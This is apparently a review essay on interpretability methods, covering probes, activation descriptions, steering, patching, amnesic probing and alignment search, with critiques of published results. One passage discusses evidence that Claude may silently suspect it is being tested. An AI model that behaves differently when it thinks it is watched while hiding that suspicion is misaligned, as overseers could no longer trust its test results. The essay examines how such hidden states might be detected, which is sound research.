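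A high figure doesn't show that the descriptions contain privileged information. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's first layers, up to the layer the vector came from. If a description repeated the input word for word, the reconstructor could in principle recompute the vector almost exactly. The objective therefore rewards text inversion, and the starting summaries encourage it too. The published descriptions contain many quotations and near-quotations of the input.

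The descriptions also contain false claims. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. The researchers found that the false claims usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. So they read the descriptions for repeated themes and check important conclusions by other means.

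One such check helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one Russian example, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The descriptions suggested where to look, and the training data independently confirmed the cause.

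The evidence is weaker for the claim that the descriptions reveal when Claude suspects a test without saying so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But a language model given only the text of the conversations would probably show the same pattern, since it could also detect that a scenario looks artificial. Comparing its descriptions with those decoded from the vectors would show whether the vectors add information beyond the text.

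The researchers also tested whether a description corresponds to something that affects the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and recorded the vector at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit, although the word wasn't in the line, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's vector at the line break.

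With a strong enough addition, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The shift is good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into directions the model responds to. It is weaker evidence that the original vector held a plan to write "rabbit", because adding a strong "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even if the model had not yet chosen one.

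## Interventions: whether the model uses what the decoder reads

A decoder can read the sum 42 perfectly from a vector even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Later layers may recompute the sum from the operands, or the prompt may only require the model to say whether the numbers are even. The sum is decodable if some decoder can predict it from the vector, and explicit if a simple decoder can do so with little data. The model uses the sum if changing it in the vector changes the output to match. The controls and measures of effort described so far help assess whether the sum is decodable and explicit. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's vectors while it runs.

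A model can represent a variable explicitly without learning a rule for using it that holds outside the training range. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to continue a pattern from examples, such as points that follow $y = z\cdot x$ for a hidden $z$. Some of the models had to summarise the examples in one short vector before they received a new $x$. These models often learned to put $z$ in that vector, but on regression tasks they predicted poorly when $x$ came from a wider range than in training. Versions with the correct formula built in did much better.

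### Removing, pushing and replacing

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at each position of a transformer as a running sum to which each layer adds its output. A researcher can edit the sum after any layer, and the later layers compute from the edited version.

To remove a property, the researcher takes the decoder's weights as a direction $w$ of length one and subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

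$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

The decoder's score $w\cdot h'$ is then zero for every input. Other directions may still predict the property, so the researcher trains a new decoder on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no new decoder does better than guessing.

To push a vector towards a property, which researchers call steering, they add a direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$:

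$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction can come from a decoder's weights, or from the difference between the average vectors of two groups of inputs.

The third method, often called patching, replaces a vector with one from another run. In "17 + 25", the units add up to 12 and carry a 1 into the tens column. In "12 + 25", nothing carries. If a researcher copies the whole vector from the second problem into the first, the model may answer 37, which shows only that the vector affects the answer. In a narrower test, the researcher rotates both vectors into new coordinates and copies only the coordinates thought to hold the carry. The model should then answer 32, which is not the answer to either problem.

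This example shows how an intervention can help determine whether the decoder learned the task. If the vector held only the digits 7 and 5, and the decoder had learned to predict a carry when the units digits are large, its direction would track the size of those digits. Editing the vector along that direction would probably change the units digit of the answer too, so an answer of exactly 32 is hard to explain this way. The decoder takes no part in producing the output, so the later layers must be using the edited coordinates as a carry.

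A strong edit can change the output regardless of what the model had computed, so a successful edit, like the one to the rabbit rhyme, doesn't prove that the original vector held the property. The researcher also needs the decoder's results on unedited vectors to argue that the model normally encodes the property there. The Othello edits were convincing because both kinds of evidence agreed.

### Properties the training task did not need

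Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the link between decoding and use without editing any vectors. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then tested whether a decoder with one hidden layer could tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

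| How the network forms its sentence vector | Pretrained word vectors: mixed tenses | Pretrained: past only | Random word vectors: mixed tenses | Random: past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Recurrent network, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

The decoder's accuracy barely changed when the task no longer required tense. Most of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell by about 20 points, whether or not tense varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues take the remaining accuracy of 61 to 64% as a sign that networks encode tense incidentally. But an untrained network might have scored about as well, and their comparison doesn't include one.

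In their artificial task, which is clearer, a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a decoder could still detect it well above chance. With smaller vectors, the decoder became less accurate, while the network did its own task equally well. This suggests that a large vector keeps irrelevant facts partly because it has room for them.

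This design isn't available for most questions about language models. Almost any property of a text can help predict the next word, so researchers can't easily build a training set that makes a property useless. They can instead remove the property from a trained model.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the repeated procedure described above to remove six grammatical properties from BERT's final vectors, then measured how well BERT could still name the word at each position. BERT started at 94% accuracy because the input included the word itself. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since removing directions damages a vector regardless of what those directions encode.

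| Property | Always guessing the most common label | Decoder accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
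| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a decoder can read. A linear decoder could find phrase boundaries, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the final layer.

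They also report that decoder accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude. This figure deserves less weight because the damage in the table was always greater when more directions were removed. The number removed ranged from 22 to 738 and depends partly on how many labels the property has. Once the damage from random removal is subtracted, the same table gives a rank correlation of about 0.58 between decoder accuracy and the remaining damage. With only six properties, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

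Some rows are also hard to interpret because so many directions were removed. A BERT vector has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little of the vector. In a second experiment, a marker replaced the word and BERT had to guess it from the context. The count for grammatical relations there reached 820, more than the vector has dimensions, and BERT still guessed 4.67% of words correctly after both the real and the random removals. The comparison therefore gives no evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

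The 12 part-of-speech tags give a fairer test. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 57.0% to 33.3% when Elazar and colleagues removed the tag information, but only to 54.6% when they removed random directions. Accuracy fell much more for determiners such as "a" (from 82.3% to 16.6%) than for nouns (from 42.9% to 34.3%). This makes linguistic sense, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In some sentences, removing the tag information changed BERT's prediction from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

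Removal can also take out other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct tags back and retrained its output step. Accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. They interpret such recoveries as a sign that they had removed little besides the tags. But the correct tag of a hidden word is a strong clue to the word, so adding it could have made up for the loss of other information.

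Removal can also be incomplete. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so it would leave the exclusive-or of two separately stored bits untouched, and a later layer could still compute it. Elazar and colleagues also removed the tags from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn. When the word was in the input, new decoders on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Those layers had either recovered the tags from traces that the linear procedure missed or recomputed them from other positions. A small effect on the output after such a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the property.

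### Geometric constraints that models don't report

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, compared decoders with models' own answers on technical drawings. Each input is a text list of the lines, circles and other shapes in a drawing, with their coordinates. A linear decoder classified the relation between two shapes as one of eight kinds, including parallel, tangent and no constraint. Its F1, averaged over the eight kinds, was 0.68 to 0.73 across eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models chose from the same labels by completing a line of text, and scored only 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for models' bias toward particular labels raised the range to 0.14 to 0.38.

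The gap alone doesn't show that the models had computed the relations. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard nonlinear classifier, reached about 0.70 from the raw coordinates when trained on the full training set, so a predictor can learn the task without a language model. The labels also record which constraints a designer set, so two parallel lines can be labelled "no constraint". The decoder could learn this convention from its labels, while the model had to guess it.

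The results with little data are more informative. Liang and colleagues gave each method the same 400 labelled pairs. They also used these pairs to fine-tune the models themselves by training a small set of added weights.

| F1 on the same test pairs | Model's answer, no training | Trees on raw coordinates | Linear decoder on vectors | Model's answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
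| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The decoder's advantage over the trees suggests that the vectors encode the relations in a form that is easier to learn. A short description length would suggest the same. Fine-tuning then made the models report the relations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can also change the vectors, so its success doesn't show that the models already had the answers and lacked only a way to express them.

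The interventions are weak evidence that the model uses what the decoder reads. The patching experiment added noise to one shape, restored its clean vector at a later layer, and tested whether the original prediction returned. At layer 4, it returned in 75 to 84% of cases. But the decoder, not the model, made that prediction, so the experiment shows that the decoder depends on the shape's vector, which would be true even if the model never used the relation.

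The steering experiment measured the model's own answers. Liang and colleagues added the average difference between "parallel" and "no constraint" pairs to the vectors of both shapes. At the greatest strength, this changed the answer to "parallel" in 0 to 7% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 8.2% for random directions. The models may not use the relation when they answer. It is equally possible that the average difference is a poor direction, since parallel lines can lie at any angle and the vectors may encode each case differently. The steering may also have been too weak. They scaled the direction to length one and multiplied it by at most 8, which could be a large change in one model and a small one in another.

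### Carries that the decoder's direction does not move

The carry test described above resembles one in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Its probes recovered carries about equally well from two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after the final stage of reinforcement learning. But shifting the vectors along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly.

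The paper also reports two kinds of replacement, using pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column. Changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. The first method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of a vector to swap. After training on 1,024 pairs, it produced the predicted answer on 1.6% of 64 new pairs for the earlier version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. The second method copied whole vectors at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, and it never produced the predicted answer.

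This criterion is much stricter than checking whether the output changed, and it is the right one for a claim about carries because a method that also changed other digits could be acting on the operands. The paper mentions several possible explanations for failing it: the model may spread the carry over many places or encode it nonlinearly, or the experiments may have edited the wrong positions.

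Another possibility is that the model rereads the carry from its own written working. The paper has some evidence for this. Blocking the final model's attention to the step that applied a carry hurt its answer about as much as blocking attention to a random step. Also blocking the preceding step, where the carry first appears, hurt the answer more than blocking a random pair. An edit to one copy of the carry could therefore fail even if the model uses carries throughout.

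### Vectors that steer without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports a mismatch in the other direction. It tests six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on twelve simple tasks, such as giving a word's plural or a country's capital. For each task, the experimenter averaged the model's vectors over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without them. The experimenter then added this difference, called a function vector, to the model's vectors on new prompts without examples.

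The main decoder in this study was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a vector from an earlier layer and has no trained weights of its own. It counted as successful if the correct word was among its ten most probable tokens at some layer for more than 10% of the examples. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the resulting answers were correct.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, ten could be steered but not decoded, and three could be decoded but not steered. A version of the lens with a learned correction for each layer closed almost none of the gaps. A decoder with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten, so the answer was present there in a form the lens couldn't read. No decoder found it in the other five.

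Trained decoders could score well without reading the object from the vector, and a control task identified six such false positives. When the task was to name an object's colour, for example, they put the right colour in their top ten over 82% of the time, but there are so few common colours that a decoder can do this by listing the most frequent ones. Accuracy alone would have made the gap between steering and decoding look smaller than it was.

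The two methods target different things, which helps explain the gap. The lens tests for the answer, such as "Paris", in a model that has received no worked examples. The function vector appears to encode an instruction, roughly "give the capital", that later layers carry out. Even function vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave no coherent list of words when passed through the output step. They also worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, so the answer may not exist yet at the layers where steering works.

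The five remaining cases are also weak evidence that the answer was absent. Each task had only 60 to 95 pairs of words, and a trained decoder can hardly learn to name a capital that never occurs in its training data. Steering also had an advantage, because its score was the best over all layers and strengths. The study does show that an intervention can succeed even when a decoder fails.

### When the intervention learns the task

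Distributed alignment search and similar methods train part of the intervention, which brings back the original problem. A trained map converts the vector $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with those from another input, and the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into a vector for the model. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the model's outputs match those of a proposed algorithm under the same swap. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

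In most studies $\phi$ is linear, for example a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, the method can match essentially any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs give different vectors at every layer, and that at every layer each possible output can be reached from some vector. The network must also have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

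The reason is similar to the one that made mutual information trivial. If every input has its own vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and supply a vector that produces that output. The network only has to turn the supplied vector into an answer.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The researchers trained maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on held-out examples.

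With a flexible nonlinear map, the swaps worked perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task, so their success mostly reflected the map. They worked less well in the two smallest models after full training, although those models couldn't do the task either. With a linear map, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. It roughly followed that model's accuracy during training, so it tracked what the model had learned.

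So an intervention with a trained map needs the same controls as a decoder. Running the search on a randomised copy of the model would have shown immediately that the perfect scores did not depend on the model's training, and reporting results for maps of increasing size would show how much of each score comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues point out that probing researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and that causal methods face the same problem.

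Restricting the map to rotations avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. If Olmo stores the carry nonlinearly, a method that swaps a learned linear part of the vector would miss it, which could explain why the carry swaps failed. A more flexible map might have produced every predicted answer, but it could have done so by computing the carries itself.
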